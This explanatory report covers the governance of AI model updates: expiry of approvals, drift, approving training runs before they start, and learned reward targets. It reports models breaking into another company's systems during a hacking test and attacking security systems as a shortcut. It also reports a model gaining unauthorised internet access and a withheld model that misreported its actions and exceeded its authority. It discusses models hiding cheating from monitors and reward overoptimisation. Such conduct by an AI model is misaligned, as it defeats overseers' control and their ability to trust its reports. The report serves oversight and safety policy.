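*Implementing technology change*, by the UK's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), analysed records of more than a million changes that financial firms made in 2019. Boards approved over 90 per cent of the major changes they reviewed, and some rejected none all year. Major changes caused incidents 3.8 per cent of the time, compared with 1.6 per cent for all changes. Emergency changes, which go through some review steps faster, caused incidents 1.5 per cent of the time, although the FCA notes that staff may not have opened a new incident when one was already open.

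These figures don't show that the boards were useless. Major changes are riskier to begin with, and a team that expects questions may fix a fault before the meeting. The FCA also found that firms whose governance arrangements had lasted more than a year had proportionally fewer incidents. But firms in the sample averaged 35,000 changes each, which implies only about thirty firms, and a correlation across so few is weak evidence.

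Octopus Deploy's *Change Advisory Boards Don't Work*, which is firmly against the boards, mentions that companies sometimes set them up after a series of failed releases. If a board brought such a company's record back to average, it would look in the surveys as if it had done nothing.

The findings also may not apply to models, because the surveys can only include failures that somebody noticed. If an update raised missed urgent messages from 160 a month to 200, the assistant would keep running and the clinics might never record a failure. A team with no review could therefore report a low failure rate.

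DORA recommends that colleagues review each other's changes during development, with automated tests to catch what they miss. A colleague can't review a retrained model by reading it, so the nearest equivalent is a test by people outside the team, which the clinics' quality office already runs. The team also can't easily make its updates smaller, because splitting one retraining into ten would require ten rounds of testing, each using part of the error budget.

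The research is more relevant to a committee that meets after the tests, reads a summary and votes. Such a meeting is likely to add delay and catch little. DORA still recommends that boards have a say in decisions that trade speed against business risk, and the clinics' committee makes such a decision when it sets the margin for missed messages. If it does this before training, the signatory only has to confirm at the end that the candidate met every condition, that open-ended testing found no reason to stop, and that the hash matches the version tested.

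### Conditions attached to the signature

NIST's authorisations come with terms and conditions, and the official can withdraw the authorisation if the system's owner breaks them. For the clinics, the conditions might be that the assistant handles only adults' messages, gets no new tools, and is regularly checked by nurses. The last condition is easy to overlook, because moving the nurses to other work wouldn't change how the assistant behaves. But nobody would then find out if it got worse.

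The approval should also record what would make it wrong. Under its *Frontier Governance Framework*, OpenAI documents why it considers a model's risks acceptable and the foreseeable conditions in which that justification may no longer hold. OpenAI (2026) published the framework in May to explain how its practices fit new laws in California and the EU. The clinics' committee might record its assumption that 2 per cent of messages are urgent. In a flu epidemic that share could double, and nurses who could handle 130 urgent messages a day might not keep up with 260.

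NIST doesn't allow interim authorisations, but an official may grant a short authorisation, with its own end date, to test a system in real use. The clinics could authorise the release to a tenth of patients this way. The approval would last three weeks, with two weeks to collect 190 urgent messages and one for the nurses' findings to arrive.

### Four ways for an approval to end

Permission to update a model should lapse if the team doesn't use it. If the committee approves a retraining in January and the team starts in November, the messages and the incumbent model may have changed. EU law has a similar rule for medicines. According to EUPATI, a training programme for patients, an authorisation lapses if the company hasn't put the medicine on the market within three years.

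The permission to run the new version can end in several ways:

| The approval ends after | Example for the clinics | Works well for | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| A date | Five months from release | Slow decline | Ignores sudden change |
| An amount of use | 600,000 messages | Harm that grows with use | Ignores change in a quiet period |
| An event | A children's clinic joins the group | Changes people can name beforehand | Somebody has to report the event |
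| A failed check | 13 misses among 190 urgent messages | A sudden, large decline | Often misses a small one |

Airlines use limits of the second kind when they replace certain engine parts after a set number of flights. The clinics receive 600,000 messages in three months, about 12,000 of them urgent. If the assistant missed 1 percentage point more of the urgent messages than before, a 600,000-message limit would cap the extra misses at about 120. With only an end date, the extra misses would double if the number of patients doubled. The committee can use all four limits and let the approval end when the first is reached.

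### Expiry rules in use

US federal agencies used to reauthorise their systems every three years. NIST now also allows ongoing authorisation, in which the authorising official sets a review frequency instead of an end date. The system must already have an ordinary authorisation, and the organisation must have a robust continuous monitoring programme. Under the rule quoted in Rise8's *Ongoing Authorization*, the official reviews the monitoring results on schedule and, if the risk is still acceptable, acknowledges accepting it. Events such as a new vulnerability, a significant change to the system or a change of authorising official can also prompt a review. Agencies were slow to switch, according to GovInfoSecurity's *Abolishing the Triennial Security Reauthorization Rule*.

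The EU can authorise a medicine for a serious disease before the company has complete clinical data, provided the company finishes the missing studies. Under *Commission Regulation (EC) No 507/2006* (2006), this conditional authorisation lasts one year. The company must apply to renew it at least six months before it ends and report on the progress of the studies. The expert committee then has 90 days to give its opinion. Once the company has met its obligations, it can receive an ordinary authorisation. This scheme comes closest to what a new model needs, because renewal depends on evidence that didn't exist when the regulator first authorised the medicine.

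Under the EU AI Act, some high-risk AI systems need a certificate from a notified body, an independent organisation that checks them against the Act. According to the European Commission's *Article 44*, a certificate lasts at most five years for AI in products already covered by EU safety law, and at most four for the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, such as recruitment. An extension requires a new assessment. The notified body can also suspend, restrict or withdraw a certificate early if the system stops meeting the requirements and the provider doesn't correct it in time. But the Act lets providers of most Annex III systems assess their own systems without a certificate, so these time limits don't apply to them.

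In their 2011 guidance, US regulators told banks to review each model at least once a year. The version that replaced it in April 2026 sets no interval and bases the timing of validation on the model's purpose, its method and how often the bank changes it. Banks can't be penalised simply for departing from the new guidance, which doesn't cover generative or agentic AI. The OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026), a notice from one of the three regulators, says they plan to ask for information about banks' use of both.

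**OpenAI's model reports.** For its most capable models, OpenAI decides every six months whether to update the report on their risks. It considers an update unnecessary if the model's capabilities haven't materially changed, if a more capable model is due within a month, or if the model counts as similarly safe or safer under the EU's code of practice. Evidence that seriously undermines the earlier judgement, such as a serious incident, triggers an update at any time. The six-monthly decision concerns the report, and OpenAI's framework has no rule that ends permission to use the model if the company misses the decision. The first exception is also open to interpretation, because a model can become riskier without any change to its weights. OpenAI warns in the framework that people may later find ways to get more out of a model than its first tests revealed.

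Neither section 515C nor the FDA's guidance sets an expiry date for change control plans. A manufacturer could therefore retrain a device in its eighth year under acceptance criteria from its first. The criteria might still be sound, but no rule requires anyone to check.

### How models age

The right interval depends on how quickly a model gets worse, which varies widely. Vela and colleagues (2022), in *Temporal quality degradation in AI models*, trained four standard kinds of model on data from healthcare operations, transport, finance and weather, and measured their errors over time. Performance declined in 91 per cent of the model-dataset combinations. Some models got worse gradually. Others did well for a long time and then failed abruptly, so good past performance did not guarantee that a model would keep working well.

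Models can also age in less obvious ways. For *Calibration drift in regression and machine learning models for acute kidney injury* (2017), Davis and colleagues built seven models from admissions to US veterans' hospitals in 2003 and tested them on the next nine years of admissions. The models ranked patients by risk as well as before, but all of them increasingly overestimated the risk. The error grew over time for the regression models and stayed small for the machine-learning ones.

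This kind of ageing could affect the clinics because the assistant marks a message urgent when its score exceeds a fixed threshold. The urgent queue would fill with routine messages if the scores drifted upwards, and the assistant would miss more urgent messages if they drifted downwards. This could happen even if the assistant still ranked every message in the right order, in which case adjusting the threshold might fix the problem without retraining.

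Neither study tested language models, so the clinics have to measure how quickly their own model declines. The quality office can run a stored version on labelled messages from several consecutive quarters and compare its misses from quarter to quarter.

### Working out the date

Suppose the share of urgent messages missed rises by 0.2 percentage points a month through data drift, and the committee tolerates a rise of 1 point. The assistant reaches the limit after five months. If a renewal takes a month, the quality office has to start it by the end of month four. In general, the latest starting time is

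$$t = \frac{m-u}{r} - L$$

where $m$ is the tolerated rise, $u$ the part of it that the version had already used at release, $r$ the monthly drift and $L$ the time a renewal takes. A version that was 0.4 points worse than its predecessor at release would reach the limit after three months, so the renewal would have to start by the end of month two.

The tolerated rise also causes extra missed messages before the limit is reached. Over the five months, the excess would average half a point, which is 20 missed messages a month, or 100 in total.

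Monitoring alone is unlikely to reveal such a slow decline, but an end date protects patients even when nobody has noticed a problem. At the end of month five the assistant misses 5 per cent of urgent messages instead of 4, and the clinics' rule of 13 misses among 190 would then trigger only about 16 per cent of the time. Even if nurses labelled 2,000 urgent messages at release and another 2,000 four months later, the expected rise of 0.8 percentage points in the miss rate would be statistically significant only about one time in three.

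The clinics plan to retrain every three months, so a new version will usually replace the old one before the old one's approval ends. The end date matters when a candidate fails its tests. The current version then stays in use past month three, and the team has about a month to produce a better candidate before the quality office must start the renewal.

### When the date arrives

One option is to stop using a system when its approval expires. US contractors, for example, must stop processing classified information on a system as soon as its authorisation expires, according to the NISP Authorization Office's *Risk Management Framework (RMF)* (2018). They should apply for renewal 90 days before that date, and the agency aims to decide within 30 days.

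Under the EU regulation on conditional medicines, by contrast, if the company applied to renew the authorisation in time, it stays valid until the Commission decides, so that a medicine leaves the market only for reasons of public health. Patients who depend on a medicine shouldn't lose it because the decision is late, but a late decision also prolongs the use of a medicine that may turn out not to work.

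The clinics can stop using the model for only a day or two, because nurses could not read every message for longer than that. Returning to the previous version may not help, because it would receive the same changed messages from patients.

That leaves an extension, which the committee should limit in advance. It might allow a single extension of one month, and only if the renewal started on time. During that month the excess would average 1.1 points, or 44 missed messages. The committee could reduce that number by, for example, having nurses read all messages from patients over 75. When a bank urgently needs a model before validation is complete, the bank guidance similarly recommends limiting its use, watching it more closely and telling the people affected about its limitations.

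### Renewal without new evidence

A renewal can easily become a formality. If the quality office runs an unchanged model on the same 2,000 urgent messages as last time, it will get nearly the same score, and the signatory will learn nothing about drift.

The committee can prevent this by requiring every message in a renewal test to date from after the previous approval. Finding 2,000 new urgent messages takes the nurses about 280 hours, or 70 hours a month over four months. If the clinics can't spare that much time, they can use a smaller sample, but the committee should then lower the limit on the measured rise, because the measured rise could fall further below the true one by chance.

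Repeated renewals deserve suspicion even when each looks reasonable. In the medicines procedure, the expert committee may change the deadlines for the missing studies, so a company that keeps falling behind could hold its conditional authorisation for years. The clinics could require a full review after two renewals, with a signatory who didn't approve either of them. A new signatory is more likely to ask why the team still hasn't produced a better version.

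### When the supplier sets the date

A customer who rents a model has another end date to watch, the day the supplier retires that version. The customer then has to change models, whether or not the old one still works well.

Suppose a supplier retires each version after twelve months, and the clinics need three months to test one. They can use a version from month three to month twelve, but must start testing its successor in month nine, so they spend a third of each version's period of use testing its replacement. If the supplier gave only two months' notice of the retirement, the clinics would have to run a partly tested model or switch the assistant off.

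Most firms in the FCA's review didn't effectively track changes by their suppliers, and said that suppliers often didn't announce them. Changes caused 22 per cent of the incidents that firms traced to third parties. People at the FCA's workshops suggested using contracts to require clearer notice. The clinics' notice period should be longer than the time they need for testing, and the old and new versions should both be available throughout it.

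The quality office should also store the old version's answers to the test messages before the supplier withdraws that version. The committee's test counts the urgent messages that only one of the two versions misses, and nobody can work out that number later without those answers.

If the replacement fails the test, the committee has to compare it with what will still be available once the current model is retired, such as another supplier's model or nurses reading every message. The clinics could avoid forced retirement by running an openly available model on their own computers, but they would then have to find and fix its security faults themselves, and the model would still become outdated.

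## Approving a training run before it starts

The clinics' committee decides before training so that nobody can adjust the tests to fit a result. The training puts no patient at risk, because the unfinished model only sorts stored messages and writes replies that nobody receives. Companies that build the most capable language models can't assume that training is harmless, because their models run programs and use tools during reinforcement learning. An unfinished model can therefore damage real computer systems before anyone proposes releasing it.

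### Why release is too late

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a test of their hacking skills. A rule about releases would not have applied, since OpenAI was only testing the agents. In *Path to Astra* (2026), OpenAI concluded from later tests that the safeguards on its released products would have prevented the break-in, which suggests that its products were better protected than its research.

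The idea of controlling development predates this incident. In 2023 the UK government advised AI companies to set risk thresholds in advance, commit to safeguards for each, and be prepared to pause development if the safeguards weren't ready. OpenAI's first Preparedness Framework, its policy on dangerous capabilities, had one threshold for releasing a model and another for continuing to train it, as the commentary *On OpenAI's Preparedness Framework* notes.

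OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) describes two levels of capability. A model at the High level could make existing routes to severe harm easier, and needs adequate safeguards before release. A model at the Critical level could open up new routes to severe harm, and needs safeguards during development too. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* requires these safeguards during development "irrespective of deployment plans", so they apply even if the company doesn't plan to release the model.

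### OpenAI's pauses in 2026

In early August 2026, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out the Critical level for Astra, which was still in development, because of the model's hacking ability. Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) suggested that this might be the first public case of a leading laboratory slowing a model for that reason.

In *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (18 August 2026), OpenAI reported that it had paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release while it strengthened the isolation of its research systems and extended its monitoring. It kept its largest planned reinforcement-learning run on hold for longer. In the meantime, it trained on a smaller scale to see how the models behaved, check its safeguards and gather evidence of alignment, meaning that a model acts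 as intended and accepts human oversight.

OpenAI also described a rule for halting work already under way. Detectors inspect the model's internal activity at every token and pass suspicious cases to more thorough automated investigators. The company aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes. If the alert concerns a critical security boundary, staff have another 30 minutes to show that it is false, and OpenAI expects them to pause the activity if they can't. The monitoring adds roughly 20 per cent to the computing needed for the model use it covers.

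An hour may be too long, because Knight Capital lost more than $460 million in 45 minutes. OpenAI has since built a "Control Room" that can stop a research model's output within 35 seconds of an instruction, according to the Chinese news report *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情* (IT之家). The Control Room shortens only the last step, so most of the delay still comes from detecting a problem and deciding what to do.

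OpenAI restarted the large run on 28 August, once its new safety and security requirements were in place. *Path to Astra* gives no results from the smaller-scale training and doesn't specify what would have kept the run on hold, so outsiders can't tell whether those results could have stopped the run.

OpenAI did publish some tests of Astra itself. One simulated the July evaluation, using tasks so hard that attacking the surrounding security systems was a tempting shortcut. An earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, tried this in 56 per cent of tests when it ran without its usual safeguards, while Astra never did. OpenAI didn't say how many tests it ran, so nobody else can calculate how high Astra's true rate might be.

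On 20 September, about three weeks after the restart, a model in training gained limited internet access without permission. OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models for 11 days, IT之家 reports. The controls OpenAI had strengthened in August still left at least one gap.

In November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) set out three stages in a model's life:

- **Research:** OpenAI trains and tests the model in isolated environments, without live internet access.
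- **Internal use:** employees give the model practical work.
- **External release:** people and organisations outside the company can use it.

A model needs a safety review before it moves from one stage to the next. During research, OpenAI relies mainly on isolation and monitoring, because it can't yet count on the model's alignment. Its Safety Advisory Group, made up of internal safety leaders, may examine these decisions, and a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board may oversee them. But training belongs to the first stage, so a review between stages comes too late to decide whether a run should start. OpenAI had proposed a separate check for that decision in September.

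### What the September guidelines ask for

The check is a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe in a stated use. The British nuclear industry formally introduced safety cases in 1965, according to *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026). Two papers adapted the idea to advanced AI. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) covers decisions to develop a system as well as to release it. *Safety Cases* (Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes several kinds of argument, including that a system is unable to cause a catastrophe, or that strong enough controls would prevent one. Before training, a developer has to rely heavily on controls, because it doesn't yet know what the finished model will be able to do.

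OpenAI published its guidelines on 29 September. They apply only to reinforcement learning, as The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* points out, and not to later use of the model. That report, IT之家's *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则* and Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, describe the following requirements:

| Subject | What the developer should do |
|---|---|
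| Training tasks | Check the data by hand and with AI agents, study earlier runs, and adjust graders to penalise cheating |
| Alignment tests | Include worst-case conditions, track whether the model recognises tests, and set blocking thresholds |
| Written reasoning | Hide the model's step-by-step reasoning from automated graders |
| Containment | Use partly trained models to attack the isolated environments and every service they could reach, then close the gaps |
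| Monitoring | Watch for misaligned actions live, and store records in a form that nobody can alter |
| Alerts | Pause the run automatically if nobody acknowledges a high-priority alert in time |
| Dissent | Collect objections and have staff imagine beforehand how the run could fail |
| Approval | Have several senior leaders review the safety case, each with the power to veto the run |
| Responsibility | Make the leaders in charge answer for the safety case and for incidents in their performance reviews |
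| Remaining risk | List the risks that the safeguards don't remove |
| Recovery | Be able to pause and roll back, and trace everything a misaligned model was used for |
| Incidents | Escalate by severity, investigate the causes, and disclose the findings |

The rule on written reasoning protects the monitoring. If a grader penalised a model for writing "I'll cheat here", the model might learn to cheat without writing it down.

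The rule on alerts improves on the August procedure, in which a run continued until somebody decided to pause it. Under the guidelines, the run stops if nobody responds to the alert. An employee who acknowledges the alert may still be able to keep the run going while investigating.

The guidelines cover rollback best of the four parts of an advance approval. If a misaligned model has produced data for other models or graded their answers, the developer must also be able to find those uses and remove their effects.

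The guidelines only partly cover the target behaviour. They call for tests and blocking thresholds, but none of the three accounts gives a figure, and a developer that sets its own could choose lenient ones.

None of the accounts mentions a change budget or an expiry date for the approval. A change budget could, for example, limit how much more often a model may misreport its own actions than the version it will replace. Expiry matters because the model keeps changing during the run, while the safety case describes what the developer knew at the start. OpenAI's first framework partly addressed this by requiring new tests whenever the computing effort doubled. If approval lapsed at each doubling, a run that grew to 16 times its initial effort would need four renewals.

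### Objections from safety engineering

Feakins and colleagues think that AI researchers use the term "safety case" but leave out much of the method, which other industries have practised for decades. In those industries, engineers start the safety case when development begins and revise it until the system is retired. An aircraft engine is safe to use because engineers made careful decisions throughout its design, and testing is only part of the evidence. Safety cases for AI are mostly written after development and are based on the developer having found nothing wrong with the system.

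Some cases also lack an argument. One published template links evidence directly to the claim that a system poses no risk of new kinds of cyberattack, with no explanation of why that evidence is enough. Such a case can become "paper safety", safety engineers' term for a formality that confirms a decision somebody has already made.

OpenAI's guidelines address part of this criticism by requiring the safety case before training starts and including dissent, audits and investigations. But they cover only reinforcement learning. Feakins and colleagues object to separate safety cases for each stage because decisions at one stage affect the risks at another. For example, a model might acquire hacking skills during pre-training, when it learns to predict large amounts of text, and first use them during reinforcement learning.

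The developers don't claim to have solved these problems. OpenAI calls safety cases an "aspirational north star" and doubts that it can yet make them as rigorous as those for aircraft or nuclear plants, because each new level of capability brings unplanned complexity. Researchers at Anthropic think a mathematical guarantee is probably infeasible, but they still want a clear argument that others can check, ideally with an upper limit on the probability that training or deploying the system causes a catastrophe.

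### What a smaller run can show

OpenAI used smaller-scale training as evidence about its largest run. The value of such evidence depends partly on the number of tasks. If a developer gives a model 100,000 tasks in a small run and sees no attempt to escape its isolated environment, the true rate could still be as high as 3 in 100,000, by the rule of three. A large run with 10 million tasks could then include 300 attempts, even if the model behaved as before. If the isolation stopped 99 per cent of them, three would succeed.

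The model may also behave differently after more training. In an essay published on 22 November, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wrote that the company's models began to improve markedly at mathematics and cybersecurity once they reached a certain quality of training, according to The Geek's *OpenAI предложила ограничить мощность будущих нейросетей ради безопасности*. Their developers had not known in advance which abilities would appear.

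The misalignment that Schreiber and Goldstein studied also tended to emerge late in training, and among the open models, insecure code consistently caused it in only two, both very large. A developer who tested a smaller model, or trained a large one only briefly, could easily have missed the problem.

Smaller runs are more useful for finding faults in the isolation and monitoring, provided the large run will use the same systems. As well as using smaller runs, OpenAI now requires evidence of aligned behaviour throughout training and continually has its strongest models try to break out of their isolated environments. These checks could stop a run that has started to go wrong, but only if somebody has decided beforehand which results should stop it.

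### Why OpenAI withheld GPT-6.1 Astra

On 28 September, OpenAI announced that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, the planned successor to GPT-6 Astra. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, explained the decision in a *Wall Street Journal* interview that Mowshowitz quotes. The new model was worse than its predecessor in two ways. It was more deceptive and didn't always tell users honestly what it had or hadn't done. It also exceeded its authority by going ahead with tasks without asking permission and sometimes turning to outside tools and services even when this might be unsafe.

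Four weeks earlier, OpenAI had called Astra its most aligned model to date and emphasised that it stayed within its authorised scope. The new version had lost some of that quality, which is a reason to repeat alignment tests for every update.

OpenAI said the model "didn't quite meet the bar", according to CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns*. The Preparedness Framework doesn't set this bar, because its High and Critical levels depend on what a model can do, not on how often it deceives people. After the GPT-4o episode in 2025, OpenAI promised to block releases over problems such as deception, but the promise included no numerical limit. In the quoted comments, Jain compares the model with its predecessor but mentions no published threshold. Outsiders therefore can't tell whether OpenAI applied a limit it had set beforehand or made a judgement after seeing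 the results.

OpenAI had already trained the model when it decided not to release it. Sam Altman, the company's chief executive, described the decision as a normal part of business, since the model would not have been good for users. OpenAI hopes to use the same base model for further reinforcement learning, which would preserve the work done in pre-training, usually the stage that takes the most time and money.

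Before approving another run on that base model, OpenAI could set a limit on how much worse the new version may be on each of the two faults. For example, it could allow the new version to misreport its actions at a rate at most half a percentage point higher than GPT-6 Astra's. The company could then check saved versions during the run and stop before spending the whole budget on a model it would not release.

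### Rules that a company can change

OpenAI's guidelines give the research lead, the head of safety and the chief scientist a veto over a training run. The research lead has an interest in starting the run, but giving them a veto does no harm because a veto can only stop it. The weakness is that no one outside the company has to consent to the run. Mowshowitz would ideally also give vetoes to the board and members of the technical staff. Under the Preparedness Framework, OpenAI's leadership can also reject the Safety Advisory Group's recommendations, although a board committee oversees the leadership's decisions.

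A company can also relax its rules. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* compared early policies from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind and found that all three set conditions for halting development if safeguards were inadequate. Anthropic has since removed its pledge to pause development without adequate safeguards, in a new version of its Responsible Scaling Policy that took effect on 24 February 2026. Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (February 2026) that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

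OpenAI's framework has a similar exception. If a competitor releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may adjust its own requirements. It must first confirm that the risks have changed, announce the adjustment, and judge that the adjustment doesn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It also promises to keep its safeguards more protective than the competitor's. These conditions make it harder for OpenAI to weaken its requirements without public notice, but OpenAI itself decides whether it has met them.

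Google DeepMind's 2025 framework sets alert thresholds for dangerous capabilities. When a model reaches one, a body such as the company's AGI Safety Council reviews and approves a response plan. The procedure begins with a test of an existing model, so it doesn't authorise the training that produced that model.

Anthropic did delay a training run in November 2026, nine months after it dropped the pledge. Business Standard's *Is AI development outpacing human control?* reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that pre-training of its next model would start in January instead of November. He wanted more time to improve the model's security and alignment, and said that no incident had prompted the delay. Anthropic also introduced an experimental waiting period. For 14 days after training a model that advances the state of the art, it will not use that model for research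 aimed at making later models more capable.

UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026) reports that smaller-scale research continues during the delay, and that Amodei said Anthropic would extend it if he wasn't satisfied with progress on security by January. The delay shows that a company may act cautiously even when its rules don't require it. But without a published measure of sufficient progress, nobody outside Anthropic can tell whether it should extend the delay.

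Governments have so far left much of the approval of training runs to the companies. The risk assessments in OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework apply to released models, and to internal ones only for risks such as evading oversight. Amodei has proposed that US law require companies to assess risks before every training run and before internal use. Government agencies or licensed independent organisations would test the models. But UA.News describes the regulator's power to impose a ban as applying to a model's release, so the company might still decide for itself whether to start training.

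### Proposals for shared limits

The main argument for keeping such rules flexible is that a company that stops alone falls behind. Mia Glaese, OpenAI's head of research, told reporters in August that the company would meet higher safety standards even when this slowed its work, according to Outlook Business' *OpenAI Tightens AI Testing After Rogue Agent Hacking Incidents*. By November, OpenAI was citing the competitive disadvantage of its September pause as a reason for all developers to adopt the same standards.

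In his November essay, Pachocki proposed that developers agree on capability limits and that nobody cross one until researchers reach a concrete milestone in understanding and monitoring AI behaviour. He didn't specify the first limit or when it should take effect, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI chief scientist urges industry limits on AI development*. On 30 November, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, expanded on the idea. According to People Matters' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control*, they proposed that the industry limit how far AI may surpass human abilities, and raise that limit as safety methods and human abilities improve. They also proposed that developers show they have adequate safeguards before their models cross each successive threshold.

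The first threshold would concern monitoring. Business Today's *Sam Altman warns of AI takeover* reports that Brockman has said reading a model's written reasoning may become less effective as models do more of their computation without writing it down. Before building a more capable model, a developer would therefore have to show that it could still monitor it.

To measure capability, OpenAI suggests combining other tests with perplexity, which shows how well a model predicts text. If $p_i$ is the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next at position $i$, then over $N$ tokens

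$$\text{perplexity} = \exp\left(-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\ln p_i\right)$$

A model that always gives the correct next token a probability of one in ten has a perplexity of 10, and better models have lower values. OpenAI likes this measure because models that predict better have also been more capable in general.

Pachocki concedes that the values are hard to compare between laboratories, according to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026). One reason is that companies divide text into tokens differently. Suppose two models predict a passage equally well, each giving it a total probability of $10^{-100}$. If one divides the passage into 100 tokens and the other into 80, their perplexities are 10 and about 17.8. Developers could avoid this problem by measuring prediction per character on an agreed set of texts, but they would have to keep those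 texts out of everyone's training data.

Pachocki also acknowledges that perplexity doesn't capture improvements from step-by-step reasoning, which developers often teach with reinforcement learning. A limit on perplexity alone might therefore not have covered the run that OpenAI held back in August. The other tests would have to cover that kind of training.

Outsiders also cannot check the figures OpenAI has published on its models' perplexity progress, because it calculated them with its own internal code. Its proposal leaves open how anyone would enforce the limits and what role governments should play. In September, OpenAI had proposed international technical standards for advanced AI. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει διεθνή πρότυπα ασφάλειας για τα προηγμένα μοντέλα AI* (2026) explains that OpenAI specified these were not meant as a licensing system, a compulsory check before release or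 a procedure for approving models.

Google, OpenAI and Anthropic plan to set up a joint standards body by early 2027, provisionally called the Standards Authority for Frontier AI, according to Mowshowitz. The body could decide how to measure capability and which safeguards each threshold requires. To make a shared limit credible, it would also need its own testing staff and access to unfinished models, because a company approaching the limit would have a reason to understate its model's capability.

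## When the target is itself learned

Every approval so far has relied on a target that people wrote down before training. In many updates, however, training or feedback produces part of the target. Suppose the clinics' team stops defining what makes a reply clear, and instead trains a model to predict which replies patients will rate highly, then trains the assistant to score well with that model. The safety committee could approve the update in January, but by June new ratings might have changed what counts as a better reply, even though the approval document stayed the same.

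### Where learned targets come from

A reward model is trained to score outputs, and its scores then guide the training of another model. Developers usually build one from comparisons in which people pick the better of two replies to the same message. The reward model learns to give the chosen reply the higher score, and it can then rate far more replies than people could read.

A model judge does a similar job without special training. The team gives a general-purpose language model written grading instructions, so the target depends on the judge's weights as well as on the instructions. If the supplier updates the judge, the target changes while the instructions stay the same.

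Other companies train on live feedback, such as whether a programmer keeps the code that a model wrote. The target then depends on who uses the product and what earlier versions have led them to expect.

Some agents also rewrite their own instructions or memory. In the experiments with TRUST, the agents did this while the scoring stayed fixed. But an agent could write itself a note about what makes a good answer, for example that patients like to be reassured. If it then grades its own work by that note, it has changed the target.

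In any of these cases, a model can score well while having learned something other than what people intended. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) cites the example of an agent that was rewarded for collecting a coin. The coin was always at the right-hand end of the level, and the agent learned to run to the right. An approver who had seen only those levels could not have told whether the agent's goal was to collect the coin or to run to the right.

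### Three versions and two sets of weights

Suppose the clinics score each version of the assistant out of 100 on how well it handles urgent messages and how satisfied patients are, and combine the scores into a weighted total. The committee starts with a weight of 0.8 on urgent messages and 0.2 on satisfaction. Later, a program relearns the weights from patients' ratings and puts 0.2 on urgent messages and 0.8 on satisfaction.

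| Version | Urgent messages | Satisfaction | Total with the first weights | Total with the relearned weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90 | 60 | 84.0 | 66.0 |
| B | 84 | 88 | 84.8 | 87.2 |
| C | 70 | 96 | 75.2 | 90.8 |

B replaces A because its total is higher under the first weights. After the program relearns the weights, C replaces B. Both updates passed the test in force at the time, but under the committee's original weights, C scores 8.8 points lower than the version the clinics started with.

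The weights could shift like this without anyone deciding that urgent messages matter less. Only 2 per cent of messages are urgent, so nearly all the ratings concern routine replies. A patient whose urgent message was missed may not fill in a survey. A smaller shift than the one in the example could also put C ahead of B, which happens once the weight on urgent messages falls below about 0.36.

This decline differs from bio-creep, in which small tolerated losses add up. Here the committee tolerated no loss in the total, and no test gave a wrong result by chance. Comparing each candidate with every earlier version on the latest weights wouldn't help, because C beats A by 24.8 points on those weights. If the weights then returned to 0.8 and 0.2, A would beat C and replace it. The clinics would be back where they began after three updates, each logged as an improvement.

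### The dilemma for the approver

The committee has to decide which weights apply when the two sets disagree. If the frozen criterion applies, C is rejected, and the relearned weights have no effect in exactly the cases where they differ from the old ones. If the relearned weights apply, C goes into use, and the approval signed in January doesn't limit what patients receive in June.

Requiring a candidate to pass both tests doesn't avoid this problem, because any candidate that fails the frozen criterion is still rejected. The learned target can only rank the candidates that remain. That may still be useful, and several of the partial remedies below depend on it, but it means the committee has decided not to let learning override the frozen criterion.

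The statistical gates don't solve this problem, because SGM and TRUST both assume one fixed score. In the example, the log would contain a gain of 0.8 points followed by one of 3.6, but their sum, 4.4, is meaningless because the two gains are measured on different scales.

Freezing the target isn't obviously right either. The first weights were somebody's estimate, and patients' ratings may contain information the committee lacked. The committee needs to know whether the new weights are a better estimate of the same goal or represent a different goal, but it can't tell from the weights alone.

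### Pushing too hard on a learned score

A learned target can mislead even if it is never retrained. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) measured how this happens. Because human judgements are expensive, the researchers instead used a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters to label 100,000 pairs of replies. They trained smaller reward models, the proxies, on most of those labels, and then optimised a language model to score well with a proxy. The proxy's score kept rising, while the gold score rose for a time and then fell.

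One of their methods was best-of-$n$, in which the language model writes $n$ replies and a program keeps the one the proxy scores highest. If $d$ is the square root of the KL divergence from the original model, the gold score follows

$$R(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta d)$$

where $\alpha$ and $\beta$ depend on the proxy's size and its training data. By this formula, the gold score peaks at $d = \alpha/2\beta$ and is back at its starting level at twice that distance. Any further optimisation leaves the model worse than if nobody had optimised it. The researchers chose the formula from experiments with $n$ up to 1,000, and it also held in a later one with $n$ up to 60,000. With reinforcement learning, the gold score also rose and then fell, but followed a slightly different formula.

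Larger proxies and more comparisons reduced the problem. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, the proxies did little better than chance. A KL penalty didn't improve the gold score the model reached at a given distance, and acted much like stopping training early, though the researchers warn that this result may depend on their settings. An approver can't use the proxy's own score to decide when training should stop, because that score keeps rising after quality has started to fall.

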